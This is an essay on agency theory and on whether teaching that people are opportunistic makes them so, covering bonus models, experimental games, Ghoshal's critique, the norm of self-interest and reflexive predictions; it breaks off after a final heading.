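# Self-fulfilling assumptions of opportunism in economics and management teaching

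## What does agency theory assume about people, and how is selfishness measured?

Agency theory is the economic theory of how one person, the principal, gets another, the agent, to act on the principal's behalf when the agent has other interests and better information. The standard example is shareholders and the executives who run their company, but the theory also applies to employers and employees, or clients and lawyers. In its usual form, it assumes that people serve their own interests and will cheat when cheating benefits them. Gagne and Hewett (2024) argue that the theory's assumptions still dominate management practice and education, despite decades of evidence that economic calculation is only part of what motivates people.

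Critics hold that people who learn this assumption begin to act on it. The management scholar Sumantra Ghoshal made this charge against business schools in particular. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar worry about language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. If much of that text describes AI systems as deceitful or hostile, a model may learn to behave that way. The older worry about people depends on what the theory assumes and how researchers measure selfishness.

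### A principal, an agent and a bonus

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. They argued that if both maximise their own utility, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. Their paper opens with a much older version of this idea, Adam Smith's remark in 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, will not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own.

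Suppose an owner hires a manager to launch a product. If she coasts, the launch succeeds with probability 0.4; if she works hard, with probability 0.8. Hard work costs her 10, meaning that she would want at least 10 to put up with it. The owner can see whether the launch succeeded, but he cannot see how hard she worked, and a failure may be bad luck. So he pays for success instead of effort. With a success bonus of *b*, hard work gives her 0.8*b* − 10 on average and coasting gives her 0.4*b*. She works hard if 0.4*b* is at least 10, so the bonus must be at least 25. (At exactly 25 she is indifferent, and economists usually assume that she then works.)

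That bonus costs the owner 20 on average, for effort he could have bought for 10 if he could see it. If a success is worth 100 to him, he should still pay the bonus, because he keeps 0.8 × 75 = 60 on average, against 0.4 × 100 = 40 without it. He might do better by paying a supervisor 5 to watch the manager and paying her 10 directly for working, which leaves him 65. Jensen and Meckling call this kind of spending monitoring. They define agency costs as the sum of monitoring, the agent's spending on guarantees of good conduct (bonding), and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would suit the principal best.

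Risk complicates the bargain because a bonus makes the manager's income depend partly on luck, and a manager who dislikes that will want more than 25. *Agency Theory* (Eisenhardt, 1989) traces the theory back to work in the 1960s and early 1970s on how people with different attitudes to risk share it.

The bonus the manager needs depends on the assumption that she is self-interested. Suppose she also cares about the launch for its own sake, so that success is worth *v* to her apart from any bonus. She then works hard if 0.4(*b* + *v*) is at least 10, and the bonus she needs falls to 25 − *v*. A manager who values success at 15 needs a bonus of 10, and one who values it at 25 needs none. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak study organisations whose staff believe in the mission, such as public bureaucracies and nonprofits. They find that matching people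 to missions they share reduces the need for strong financial incentives, though it can also entrench resistance to innovation.

Every version of the case has the same delegation and hidden effort. The self-interest assumption adds *v* = 0, which produces the figure of 25. One can therefore keep agency theory and change this assumption. Bosse and Phillips propose doing so in *Agency theory and bounded self-interest*, where agents pursue their own interests within limits set by norms of fairness and reciprocity.

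There is still a decent argument for assuming that a manager is selfish. An owner who offers a bonus of 25 to a manager who would have worked for nothing wastes 20 on average. An owner who offers nothing to a manager who cares only about money makes 40 instead of 60, so he also loses 20. But if a success is worth 200, misplaced trust costs him 60, while the needless bonus still costs only 20. The higher the stakes, the more sense it makes to plan for a selfish manager, even if selfish managers are rare. This calculation assumes that *v* is fixed for each manager, which the critics dispute. They think that teaching people that *v* is zero, or managing them as though it were, can lower it.

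### Self-interest and opportunism

Besides self-interest, the bonus of 25 rests on the assumption that the manager might promise to work hard and then not do it. Suppose the owner offers her 10 in return for that promise. A manager who always keeps her word would accept and do the work, even if she cared only about her own income, so the owner wouldn't need the bonus.

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, called that disposition opportunism and defined it as "self-interest seeking with guile". Lying, stealing and cheating all count, but Williamson thought subtler deceit, such as withholding or distorting information, was more common. Opportunism can occur before a contract, when an insurance applicant hides how poor a risk he is (adverse selection), or after it, when the insured person stops taking care (moral hazard). Williamson distinguished opportunism from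 simple self-interest seeking, in which people use every lawful advantage but answer questions truthfully and keep their agreements. If everyone were like that, a general clause promising candour and cooperation could replace most of a complicated contract. In the example, the honest but selfish manager costs the owner 10 and the opportunist costs him 20.

Economists disagree about whether to distinguish opportunism from ordinary self-interest. A blog post, *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?* (2006), treats opportunism as self-interest applied to more of a person's choices, including whether to lie. This seems right in theory, because someone who cares only about her own gain has no reason to rule out lying, so a manager's honesty must come from some other motive. A textbook chapter, *Transaction cost economics and the firm*, defines opportunism so broadly that it covers a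 used-car seller who merely doesn't tell a buyer what he knows about the car's quality, and the chapter admits that this goes well beyond natural usage. The distinction is still useful for studying how teaching affects people, because a course might make students less generous without making them less honest.

### An assumption, a description or advice

"People are self-interested" can be an assumption for building models, a claim about how people are, or a recommendation. Using the assumption doesn't require believing the claim, just as fitting a door lock doesn't accuse most passers-by of burglary. Williamson (1993) defended the assumption of opportunism in much this way in *Opportunism and its Critics*. He argued that most people go about their business most of the time with little or no thought of cheating, and that contracts need safeguards to protect them from a determined minority.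 But his assumption was still partly a description of people. In his 1985 book, he presented opportunism as a concession to "human nature as we know it" and admitted that the resulting picture was "stark and rather jaundiced".

Jensen (1994), one of the founders of agency theory, argued instead in *Self-Interest, Altruism, Incentives, & Agency Theory* that self-interest does not exclude altruism. Even Mother Teresa was not a perfect agent, because she wanted to help the poor of Calcutta and would not have devoted her time to whatever ends an employer chose. In this sense, agency problems require only that people have preferences of their own. The point is sound, but if *v* can be anything, the theory no longer implies a bonus of 25, or any particular bonus. Definite predictions come from the narrower self-interest model in textbooks, in which people maximise their own payoff and care about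 nobody else's. Economists call the imaginary person who behaves this way *homo economicus*, and experimenters compare real people with this model.

It is harder than one might expect to keep recommendations about how people should behave out of agency theory. Agency theorists often use "normative" only for the question of how a principal should design a contract, and Jensen and Meckling set even that question aside. Yet in 1994 Jensen described a broader model, in which people are rational, resourceful maximisers and can be altruists, as an account of "how humans should behave". *The Uses and Abuses of Agency Theory* (Heath, 2009) offers a qualified defence of the theory, which begins by separating its essential commitments from widespread misinterpretations. A lecturer may well respect that separation, but students may still take a simplifying assumption as a fact about their future colleagues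 or as advice on how to behave.

### Four games

Experimenters measure selfishness by giving people real money and letting them choose between keeping it and doing something for others. Most of the research on students uses four games. The stakes below come from Ifcher and Zarghamee's *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, a study of 276 students at Santa Clara University in 2016.

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $5. If only one defects, the defector gets $20 and the cooperator gets nothing. A self-interested player defects whatever she expects the other to do, because she gets $20 rather than $10 if the other cooperates, and $5 rather than nothing if the other defects. Two such players end up with $5 each, when they could have had $10 each by cooperating.

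The **public goods game** extends the same conflict to a group. Four players start with $20 each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of what each put in. If everyone contributes everything, the pot of $80 becomes $120 and each player leaves with $30. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot of $60 becomes $90 and each player receives $22.50. The free rider also keeps the original $20 and so leaves with $42.50. A player gets back only 37.5 cents of each dollar she contributes, so the self-interest model predicts that nobody will contribute and all four will leave with $20.

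In the **ultimatum game**, one player, the proposer, gets $20 and must offer some of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; if he refuses, neither gets anything. A self-interested responder accepts any positive offer, because a dollar is better than nothing. If a self-interested proposer knows this, she offers the minimum, which was $1 in this experiment.

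The **dictator game** removes the responder's veto. One player divides $20 as she likes, and the other must accept what he is given. The self-interest model predicts that she will keep all of it.

On average, people do not play like this. Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, recounts that in the public goods experiments Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames published in 1981, most groups contributed between 40 and 60 per cent of their money, although economics graduate students contributed only about 20 per cent. Before any lesson, the Santa Clara students offered around $8.50 of the $20 in the ultimatum game and would turn down offers below about $4.50. Fehr and Schmidt (2006) conclude that people who depart from the self-interested choice in games like these have some form of other-regarding preference, and that the open question is when such preferences matter. This conclusion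 depends on players understanding the rules and expecting no favours in return. To guard against both problems, Ifcher and Zarghamee tested comprehension, paired players at random for each game and withheld the results until the end.

Choices that fit the self-interest model are harder to interpret. Many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect enough others to do so. A conditional cooperator who expects others to contribute nothing will also contribute nothing, as *homo economicus* would. A course that led students to expect less cooperation from others could therefore lower their contributions without changing their values. Ultimatum offers are ambiguous too, because a proposer may offer half out of fairness or out of fear that the responder will reject a lower offer. The dictator game avoids this second ambiguity because the recipient cannot refuse.

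The four games also give players no chance to lie or break a promise, so they measure self-interest but not opportunism. A dictator who keeps $20, for example, has deceived no one. Evidence about opportunism has to come from tests of honesty, such as leaving addressed envelopes of cash in classrooms and counting how many reach the addressee.

### Telling selection from teaching

If economics students keep more of their money than others do, selfish people may be more likely to choose economics (a selection effect), or the course may have changed the students (a teaching effect). Much of the literature calls the teaching effect "indoctrination", which is a somewhat loaded term.

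Researchers can separate the two by measuring both groups twice. This table shows invented figures for average contributions out of $20 in a public goods game.

| | Start of term | End of term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students | $8 | $5 | −$3 |
| History students | $10 | $9 | −$1 |
| Difference | −$2 | −$4 | −$2 |

The economics students contributed $2 less than the history students on the first day of term and $4 less at the end. The initial $2 gap is the selection effect. A researcher who compared the groups only at the end might attribute the whole $4 to the course. Following only the economics students would also be misleading, because their contributions fell by $3 while those of the history students, who took no economics, fell by $1. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the history students' change from the economics students' change to estimate the teaching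 effect, which is a fall of $2.

The estimate is right only if, without the course, the economics students would have changed by the same $1 as the history students. Ifcher and Zarghamee give several reasons to doubt this. Students who choose economics may be unusually susceptible to its lessons, in which case the $2 effect would apply to them but not to students forced to take the course. They also meet new classmates, join business fraternities and perhaps start buying shares, and any of these could change how they behave. Even a sound estimate would not show which part of the syllabus was responsible. Assigning lessons to students at random, as Ifcher and Zarghamee did, removes most of these doubts, but it tests the effect of a few minutes' reading rather than a degree course.

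The worry about teaching is a special case of the self-fulfilling prophecy, which Merton defined in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) as a false definition of a situation that comes true because it evokes new behaviour. A self-fulfilling theory is one whose spread causes people to behave more as it describes. In 1994 the finance scholar Michael Brennan applied this idea to agency theory, warning that if teachers went on equating rationality with self-interest, "we shall make our agency models come true". Jensen replied that the theories people profess about themselves are a poor guide to what they do, so students might learn to talk like *homo economicus* but behave as before. Measuring how students divide real money before and after they are taught comes closer to answering Jensen than questionnaires about human nature, which cannot do so.

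## How could teaching opportunism produce it?

Given Jensen's reply to Brennan, the critics need to explain how a lesson about selfishness could change a student's conduct. The lesson would first have to change something else, such as what she cares about, how she expects other people to behave, or how she runs a department ten years later. Some of the routes the critics have proposed require a change in her character and others do not, which affects what would count as evidence for them.

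### Controls and resentment

In *Bad for Practice* (1996), Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran describe one way teaching could produce opportunism. They criticised Williamson's transaction cost economics, which compares the costs of making and policing agreements to explain why firms do some things themselves and buy in others. They thought that managers who followed its advice would damage their own organisations.

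Their article begins with a joke, which a teaching exercise called *The hikers & the tiger* reprints. Two hikers wake to find a tiger near their tent, and one of them reaches for his running shoes. His partner points out that he cannot outrun a tiger. He replies that he only has to outrun his partner. People in business tell the story as a lesson about competition, but Ghoshal and Moran were more interested in what the first hiker takes for granted. He cannot be sure that his partner will stand by him, and waiting to find out could be fatal, so he deserts first. He never considers climbing a tree or lighting a fire. He may survive that night, but on later trips he will meet a faster partner or run out of partners altogether. (Williamson replied that a farsighted hiker would have chosen his companion with care and brought a weapon.)

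The joke ends before the first hiker's suspicion fulfils itself. His partner may have been ready to stay and help, but once he sees the shoes, he has good reason to run too, which makes the suspicion look justified.

The same thing happens more slowly in a firm. A manager who expects her staff to cheat will watch them, limit their discretion and tie their pay to whatever she can measure. They take this as a sign that she does not trust them, and those who had worked well because they liked the job or felt loyal to the firm now resent it. They do only what the rules require, or they cut corners where nobody is looking. When the manager finds out, she decides that she was right about her staff and adds more controls. Ghoshal and Moran distinguished opportunistic behaviour from the attitude behind it. A control can suppress the behaviour it targets and still worsen the attitude, which then affects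 work that is harder to monitor.

The earlier example of the owner and the manager shows how an owner could misread this. The manager works hard without a bonus if success is worth at least 25 to her for its own sake. Suppose it is worth 40, but the owner assumes it is worth nothing and pays a supervisor to watch her. She finds this insulting, and the value she puts on success falls to 20. When the owner removes the supervisor the next year to see what happens, she no longer works hard. He concludes that she always needed watching, although she did not need it before he hired the supervisor. If the value had fallen only to 30, she would have kept working hard, and he might have learned that he could trust her.

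The argument depends on how much controls change people's attitudes, which only experiments on control at work can show. Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023) repeat Ghoshal and Moran's claim that some forms of control signal bad intentions and weaken people's own wish to cooperate. They also describe the opposite effect, in which people who trust their organisation work better under control because they know what standard they must meet and expect to benefit from meeting it.

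The first step, from expecting opportunism to managing badly, is also open to some doubt. Ghoshal and Moran thought that worrying about opportunism takes managers' attention away from building their organisation's "collective energy". However, Lazzarini, Islam and Mesquita (2008), in *Self-interest and organizational performance*, surveyed 419 managers in the United States and Brazil and found that those who thought self-interest was common were not necessarily less concerned about fairness. Managers who cared about fairness also used performance evaluation and incentives, and units whose managers emphasised both seemed to do better. This last finding is weak because the managers judged performance themselves, against their own expectations. The survey also left out the people under them, who are the ones supposed to feel the resentment. But it suggests that many managers can believe in opportunism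 without treating everyone as an opportunist.

### Ghoshal's charge against business schools

Ghoshal and Moran were mainly concerned with how managers treat employees, but Ghoshal later turned to how professors influence managers. In *Bad Management Theories Are Destroying Good Management Practices* (2005), an essay published after his death, he wrote that business schools, by spreading amoral theories, had "actively freed their students from any sense of moral responsibility".

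Ghoshal blamed this partly on the ambition to make management a science. Scholars who wanted laws like those of physics explained what companies do by causes that left little room for anyone's intentions, and therefore little room for ethics. He also thought the comparison with physics failed because managers can read a theory and start to act on it, even if it was wrong when they read it, whereas an astronomer's mistaken belief that the sun goes round the earth has no effect on the sun.

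Agency theory was one of Ghoshal's main examples. Corporate governance courses, he wrote, had taught students that managers cannot be trusted to maximise value for shareholders, and that companies should align the two sides' interests, for example by paying managers in stock options. After decades of this teaching, he found it unsurprising that executives awarded themselves excessive options and mistreated employees and customers at Enron, the American energy company that hid its debts and collapsed in 2001, and at other companies. Many business schools were adding ethics courses in response to such scandals, but Ghoshal thought they would do more good by dropping much of what they already taught.

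This account of Enron contains two explanations. One is that executives had learned to regard selfishness as normal. The other is that companies had followed agency theory's advice on pay. That advice would have been dangerous even if no executive had ever heard of the theory, because stock options reward executives for a higher share price even if they raise it by fraud. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If an executive has options to buy a million shares at $50 and the share price rises from $50 to $60, she gains $10 million, whether the company has improved or she has hidden its debts.

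An agency theorist could accept the second explanation. The theory predicts that self-interested executives will exploit a badly designed bonus, and its defenders could say that Enron's board chose a poor measure and then failed to monitor the people it was paying. Enron's collapse is about as consistent with the theory's assumption that executives are self-interested as with Ghoshal's view that the theory corrupted them, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

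Ghoshal cited reviews of many studies that found little connection between a company's performance and the independence of its board, or between performance and whether one person served as both chair and chief executive. Agency theorists recommend independent boards and a separate chair, so these findings count against their advice, but they do not bear on whether learning the theory makes people less honest. Testing that would require comparing executives who had studied agency theory with similar executives who had not, and Ghoshal's essay contains no such comparison. He also thought that the theory's ideas had spread widely enough to reach executives who never went to business school. He may well have been right, but if everyone has absorbed the theory, there is no unexposed group left to use for comparison.

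### Institutions, norms and language

The management scholars Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton generalised the argument in *Economics Language and Assumptions* (2005). They named three ways a theory can produce the behaviour it predicts.

The first way is institutional design. People who believe a theory build pay schemes, rules and organisations to suit it, and other people adapt to them. A shop owner who thinks that sales staff care only about money might pay them entirely by commission. An assistant who used to spend half an hour helping a customer choose a cheap kettle would now earn too little from it, and would either stop or leave. A visitor would then see a shop full of people chasing commission, much as the owner had assumed. Only the owner needs to have believed the theory, so comparing students before and after a course would miss this effect, which would appear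 years later in the behaviour of the people those students employ.

The second route is social norms. A theory that describes self-interest as normal can lead people to see it as appropriate, or at least as what others expect of them. The third is language, which affects what people notice and how they interpret it. A manager who has learned to think about "shirking" may use that word when an employee has a slow week, while another manager would wonder whether the employee was ill. Language also strengthens the other two routes, since people who discuss every problem in terms of incentives are likely to solve it with incentives.

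Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton thought that a theory could spread in this way without being accurate. Felin and Foss (2008) disagree in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, arguing that theories shape reality mainly when they are true.

For the route through norms, they relied partly on studies in which economics students behaved more selfishly than others. They admitted that these studies had not tested whether the norm of self-interest linked studying economics to behaving selfishly. This is a large gap because other links are possible. In *Understanding the norm of self-interest* (2022), the philosopher Petri Ylikoski suggests that game theory might simply make students better at recognising a prisoner's dilemma or at strategic reasoning. Students could then defect because they understood the payoffs, without having adopted a norm. Ylikoski also points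 out that economics students still do not behave as the self-interest model predicts, and he doubts that the evidence justifies calling the theory self-fulfilling.

### The norm of self-interest

The psychologist Dale Miller described this norm in *The norm of self-interest* (2001, first published in 1999). He proposed that people in Western cultures believe both that self-interest is a powerful motive and that it ought to be one. As a result, they act and talk as though they cared more about their material interests than they do. On this view, much selfish behaviour is a kind of conformity to what people think others expect.

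In Ylikoski's reconstruction, the norm rests on a popular theory of motivation that money strongly influences what people do and that their opinions follow their material interests. People apply this theory mostly to others. For example, they think that paying for blood would attract many more donors but would make little difference to whether they themselves donated. Each person treats her own unselfish motives as an exception and so learns nothing from them about anyone else, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Miller thought that people learn the theory from experience, sayings such as "ethics pay", and instruction, including economics courses.

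The belief then discourages people who are willing to cooperate but see no point in doing so alone. It also makes unselfish behaviour awkward to explain. Someone who says she only wanted to help may seem to be hiding something, whereas a selfish reason sounds honest because nobody would invent one so unflattering. People avoid this suspicion by describing their kindness as self-interest, saying that they volunteer because it is fun or looks good on a CV. When they cannot find a selfish reason, they may not act at all. Rebecca Ratner and Miller argued in 2001 that people often hold back from supporting a cause they agree with but have no personal stake in, because they feel that it isn't their place.

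Charities often raise more by offering donors a small product in return, such as a candle, than by simply asking for money. In 2002, John Holmes, Miller and Melvin Lerner explained this as an "exchange fiction", in which the donor doesn't need the candle but can tell herself and others that she is buying something. Later experiments weakened this explanation. One set of results fitted the theory of cognitive dissonance at least as well. In another, researchers offered no gift and only suggested how much to give, and donations responded in much the same way. Donors may therefore take the candle as a guide to how much to give. As Ylikoski notes, the researchers behind these rival explanations did not think they had refuted the norm of self-interest, but its supporters need better evidence than the response to charity candles.

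The evidence is also divided on whether people overestimate the selfishness of others. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich found in 1999 that spouses and teammates expected one another to claim more responsibility for good results than for bad ones, but people in fact overestimated their own part in both. In 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning compared predictions with behaviour in a series of moral dilemmas. They found that people predicted others fairly accurately but were too optimistic about themselves. Epley and Dunning thought both results could be right. In their studies generosity required an immediate sacrifice, which may have made self-interest a stronger motive than it is when the sacrifice is remote.

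### What exactly would a course change?

These arguments involve four different changes, which can occur separately. A course might make students care less about other people. It might make them expect less cooperation from others. It might make them feel entitled to take an advantage they would once have been ashamed of. It might also change the rules they design when they are in charge of others.

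Ghoshal's remark about moral responsibility concerns what students find acceptable, and perhaps also what they want. In his article with Moran, the manager's expectations change first, then her rules, and then her employees' wants. The shop assistant on commission may want exactly what he wanted before. Miller's norm combines expectations with a sense of what is acceptable. So does the account in Buchter's thesis, *Promoting social norms*, which argues that microeconomics can be self-fulfilling when its textbooks and teachers promote a norm of self-interest. The thesis uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition of social norms, which is roughly that people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. A lecture could change the first belief without changing the second if students came away thinking that most people cheat and that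 everyone still disapproves of it.

Researchers would measure the four changes in different ways. Gifts in a dictator game depend on what students want and what they think is decent, but not on their expectations. Asking students to predict how others will play measures their expectations directly. Asking them to judge someone else's conduct gives some idea of what they find acceptable. Researchers could study the rules students design by making them employers in an experiment and seeing what contracts they write.

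### Why changed expectations are enough

Economics teaching can change students without corrupting them, though its critics often write as if it couldn't. A prisoner's dilemma shows why. As before, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $20 and the cooperator gets nothing.

Suppose a student would feel guilty about exploiting a partner who cooperated, and that this guilt is as bad for her as losing $15. Exploiting him is then worth only $5 to her, so she would rather cooperate and get $10. If he defects, she would feel no guilt about defecting too, and she would rather do that and get $5 than cooperate and get nothing. She is a conditional cooperator, so whether she cooperates depends on how likely she thinks he is to cooperate.

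If *p* is that probability, cooperating is worth 10*p* dollars to her on average, since she gets $10 if he cooperates and nothing if he defects. Defecting is worth $5 whatever he does, because guilt reduces her $20 to $5 if he cooperates, and she gets $5 if he defects. She therefore cooperates if 10*p* is at least 5, which means *p* is at least 0.5.

At the start of term she puts that chance at 0.6. Cooperating is worth $6 to her and defecting $5, so she cooperates. An economics course then persuades her that people are more selfish than she had thought, and she lowers her estimate to 0.4. Cooperating is now worth only $4, so she defects. She would feel as guilty as before about exploiting a cooperator, and she cares no more about money. An experimenter who recorded only her choice would correctly find that the course had made her behave more selfishly, but might wrongly infer that it had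 made her a more selfish person.

Whether the new estimate is correct depends on how many other students are like her. In each of three hypothetical large classes, 40 of every 100 students always defect, and the other 60 cooperate at the start of term. Some of those 60 would cooperate whatever they expected of others, and the rest are conditional cooperators with her preferences. The conditional cooperators all start with the correct estimate of 0.6. Then a lecturer tells each class that only 40 in 100 people cooperate, and the students believe him.

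| Always cooperate | Conditional cooperators | Always defect | Cooperate before the lesson | Cooperate after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5 | 40 | 60 | 55 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

In the second class, the lecturer's figure is false when he gives it but true by the time the students next play. This takes exactly 20 conditional cooperators in every 100, since cooperation has to fall from 60 to 40. Students who see the result have no reason to doubt him. In the third class, cooperation falls to 20, so his figure seems too high. In the first, it falls only to 55. If those students see the results, they will learn that the chance of meeting a cooperator is still above 0.5, and the five who switched to defecting will cooperate again. With these payoffs, the lesson can sustain itself only if fewer than half the class would cooperate regardless of what they expect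 others to do.

People in a real group have many different thresholds, but the general pattern is familiar from experiments. Ylikoski notes that when groups play public goods games repeatedly, even people who start out contributing hopefully soon find it futile and stop. They also dislike being taken for suckers, which matters to them apart from the money and makes them slower to cooperate next time.

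A course could instead change what the student wants. If it reduced her guilt from $15 to $12, exploiting a cooperator would be worth $8 to her, and she would cooperate only if she thought the other player's chance of cooperating was about 0.71 or more. She would defect while still believing, correctly, that it was 0.6. Her choice would be the same as that of the student who had become more pessimistic, but showing both students that 60 of every 100 classmates cooperate would lead only the pessimist to cooperate again.

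### When nobody corrects the estimate

The students in the first class recovered because they could see how everyone had played. People at work rarely get such a clear report, and what they do see is biased. Someone who trusts a colleague and gets cheated finds out that she was wrong. If she refuses to trust a colleague who would have been honest, she usually never finds out, so her excessive suspicion goes uncorrected.

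Ylikoski uses this to explain a common finding from trust games. In these games, one player can hand money to another, who receives more than the first gave up and may return a share or keep it all. Typically 80 to 90 per cent of recipients return a share, but the players deciding whether to trust them expect only 45 to 60 per cent to. The pessimistic belief lasts here without coming true. The recipient moves second and knows that the other player has trusted him, so the general cynicism gives him no reason to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players choose without knowing what the other has done, so pessimism can produce the behaviour it predicts.

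Contracts and supervision make mistaken suspicion still harder to correct. If a supplier delivers on time under a contract with heavy penalties, the buyer can attribute this to the penalties and has no way of knowing whether the supplier would have delivered on time anyway. An owner who watches his staff closely has the same problem, even if none of them resents it. Ghoshal and Moran's cycle depends on controls making people worse, but controls can also preserve a low opinion of people who have not changed. Ylikoski suggests that this may partly explain why trust is higher, or at least more accurate, within families, where people have to rely on one another and seldom draw up contracts.

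## Can a false theory of human nature make itself true?

In the hypothetical classes above, the lecturer's false figure for cooperation came true only because exactly the right number of students were ready to change their minds. Real theories may need similar luck to come true. In a 2009 paper, Felin and Foss complained that Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton had set no clear limits on self-fulfilment. If belief alone could make a false theory true, scholars could create any reality they liked by describing it, which is absurd.

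### The argument from reality and human nature

Felin and Foss thought that objective reality and human nature limit which assumptions can make themselves true. Economists have traditionally assumed both that people are self-interested and that they know all their options and the consequences of each. Felin and Foss inferred this limit from the fact that nobody has become omniscient, although students have learned both assumptions for generations. If the assumption of self-interest seems to have fared better, this may be because self-interest was already a real human motive.

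Their evidence on human nature comes mostly from psychology. Classic experiments in the 1960s suggested that pupils did better when researchers had led their teachers to expect it. Lee Jussim and other psychologists later found that teachers' expectations outside the laboratory predict pupils' results mainly because the expectations are accurate, even after allowing for pupils' abilities and interests. False expectations have small effects, which fade as pupils show what they can do. By the same reasoning, a manager who learned a false theory about employees would correct it as she got to know them.

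Felin and Foss accepted that false theories spread and can shape behaviour for a time, but they thought that theories change the world mainly when they describe it better than rival theories do. They also pointed out that nobody had rigorously linked the spread of economics to corporate scandals, and that people were selfish long before modern economics.

### Fixed people can behave in different ways

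The omniscience example shows that there are limits to how far a theory can make itself true, but it reveals little about self-interest. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton replied in *How and Why Theories Matter* (2009) that anyone can decide to put profit before other values, while nobody can decide to know everything. The example also weakens the argument that a lasting theory must be largely right, because by Felin and Foss's own account the assumption of omniscience remained central to economics even though it was false.

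A deeper problem with the appeal to human nature is that a false theory could come true even if people's characters were completely fixed. The second hypothetical class could go on cooperating at a rate of 60 per cent or 40 per cent, depending on which the students expected, with the same preferences in both cases. To rule out self-fulfilment, Felin and Foss would have to show that behaviour hardly depends on what people expect of one another, but the existence of conditional cooperators suggests otherwise.

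Ferraro and colleagues instead attacked the idea of a fixed human nature directly, saying that if it were true there would be no reason to teach students economics. This is a poor objection, since people can learn a great deal without their nature changing. They also cited a 2002 experiment in which African-American students at Stanford University earned higher grades after researchers persuaded them that intelligence can grow. That is evidence that beliefs about human nature affect what people achieve, but it doesn't show that the students' nature changed or that a false belief became true.

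Jussim's findings are a more serious problem for the critics, but teachers can discover their mistakes more easily than managers can. A teacher who underestimates a pupil still sees the pupil's work, whereas a manager who imposes controls on her staff can't see how they would behave without them. Pupils also move on to other teachers, who may judge them differently. If most managers had learned the same theory, an employee who changed jobs would face the same suspicion.

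### When the correction comes too late

Felin and Foss also discussed the bank run, Merton's original example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $20 million in cash, and its loans are worth $90 million if it waits for borrowers to repay but only $60 million if it has to sell them today. The bank is solvent, because its assets are worth $110 million if it can wait. Then a false rumour spreads that it is failing, and all the depositors ask for their money. The bank can raise only $80 million, so it fails.

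Felin and Foss argued that the depositors acted sensibly on the information they had, and that better information about the bank's finances would in time correct their mistake. They are right about the depositors, since anyone who left their money in the bank risked not being repaid. But new information can correct a false belief only while the facts still contradict it, and an auditor who visits after the money has gone will find that the bank really is insolvent.

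If sensible people can make a false rumour come true, the critics do not need to assume that people are easily fooled. Ferraro and colleagues said in 2009 that they had never implied people were, although their 2005 article had described theories becoming dominant when their language is "widely and mindlessly used". They now relied on work by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who showed how rational managers could make their industry competitive by believing that it already was.

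Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs $10 a unit to make, and the price is $100 minus $1 for every unit they sell between them. If both managers understand that extra output lowers the price, each firm makes 30 units, the price is $40 and each earns a profit of $900. If both managers instead think they are in a competitive market, where no single firm can affect the price, each will expand as long as the price is above $10. Together they make 90 units, the price falls to $10 and neither makes a profit. The theory of competitive markets predicts a price equal to cost, so the managers have no reason to doubt the theory. They would discover their mistake only if one of them cut production and noticed the price rise.

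### Conditions for a theory to confirm itself

Ferraro and colleagues accepted that many theories cannot confirm themselves and proposed conditions for those that can. A theory must describe people who can understand it and act on it, which rules out theories about planets. Someone must also change technology, rules or management practices to match the theory, and its supporters need enough power to bring about those changes. They thought economics met these conditions better than other social sciences because its ideas are common in everyday talk and economists have worked hard to influence policy.

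The first condition is stricter than their own account requires, since the shop assistant on commission did not need to know any economics. It is enough that somebody acts on the theory and that the people it describes can react.

The third condition, power, explains how a theory might spread without being true. To show that acceptance doesn't depend only on truth, Ferraro and colleagues recalled an obstetrician who demonstrated in 1848 that doctors who washed their hands saved many women in childbirth. It took three decades for Louis Pasteur's work to win wide acceptance for the idea that germs spread disease. The example supports both sides, because truth was not enough to make doctors accept the idea, but they did eventually accept it, much as Felin and Foss would expect. However, counting the employees who would have been honest without supervision is much harder than counting deaths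 in childbirth.

### Predictions that affect their own outcome

Philosophers of science had discussed related cases since the 1960s under the name of reflexive predictions. A prediction is reflexive if publishing it affects whether it comes true. Roger Buck introduced the subject in 1963, starting from Merton's work. In *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, Adolf Grünbaum agreed with Buck that calling a prediction reflexive presupposes some idea of what would have happened under normal conditions, undisturbed by the prediction. In 1973 George Romanos defined a reflexive prediction as one that comes out true or false partly because of how it is formulated and disseminated.

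Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, proposed that a prediction is reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the predicted event. This definition is weaker than Romanos's, which Kopec took to require that publication be enough by itself to make a prediction true when it would otherwise have been false. Hardly any prediction in the social sciences would meet that requirement, since chance nearly always plays some part. Suppose an economist announces that a sound bank will fail this month, the announcement raises its chance of failing from 2 to 30 per cent, and the bank fails. The prediction is reflexive under Kopec's definition, but it would not meet the stricter requirement, because the bank might well have survived the announcement.

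The economist's correct prediction is weaker evidence for the diagnosis behind it if announcing the prediction can itself cause the failure. Suppose a badly run bank has a 50 per cent chance of failing this month without the announcement and an 80 per cent chance after it. Without the announcement, failure is 25 times as likely for a badly run bank as for a sound one, so it would be strong evidence of bad management. After the announcement, failure is less than three times as likely, so it is much weaker evidence. Someone who tests the self-interest model on people who have studied it faces a similar problem.

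### Option prices and performativity

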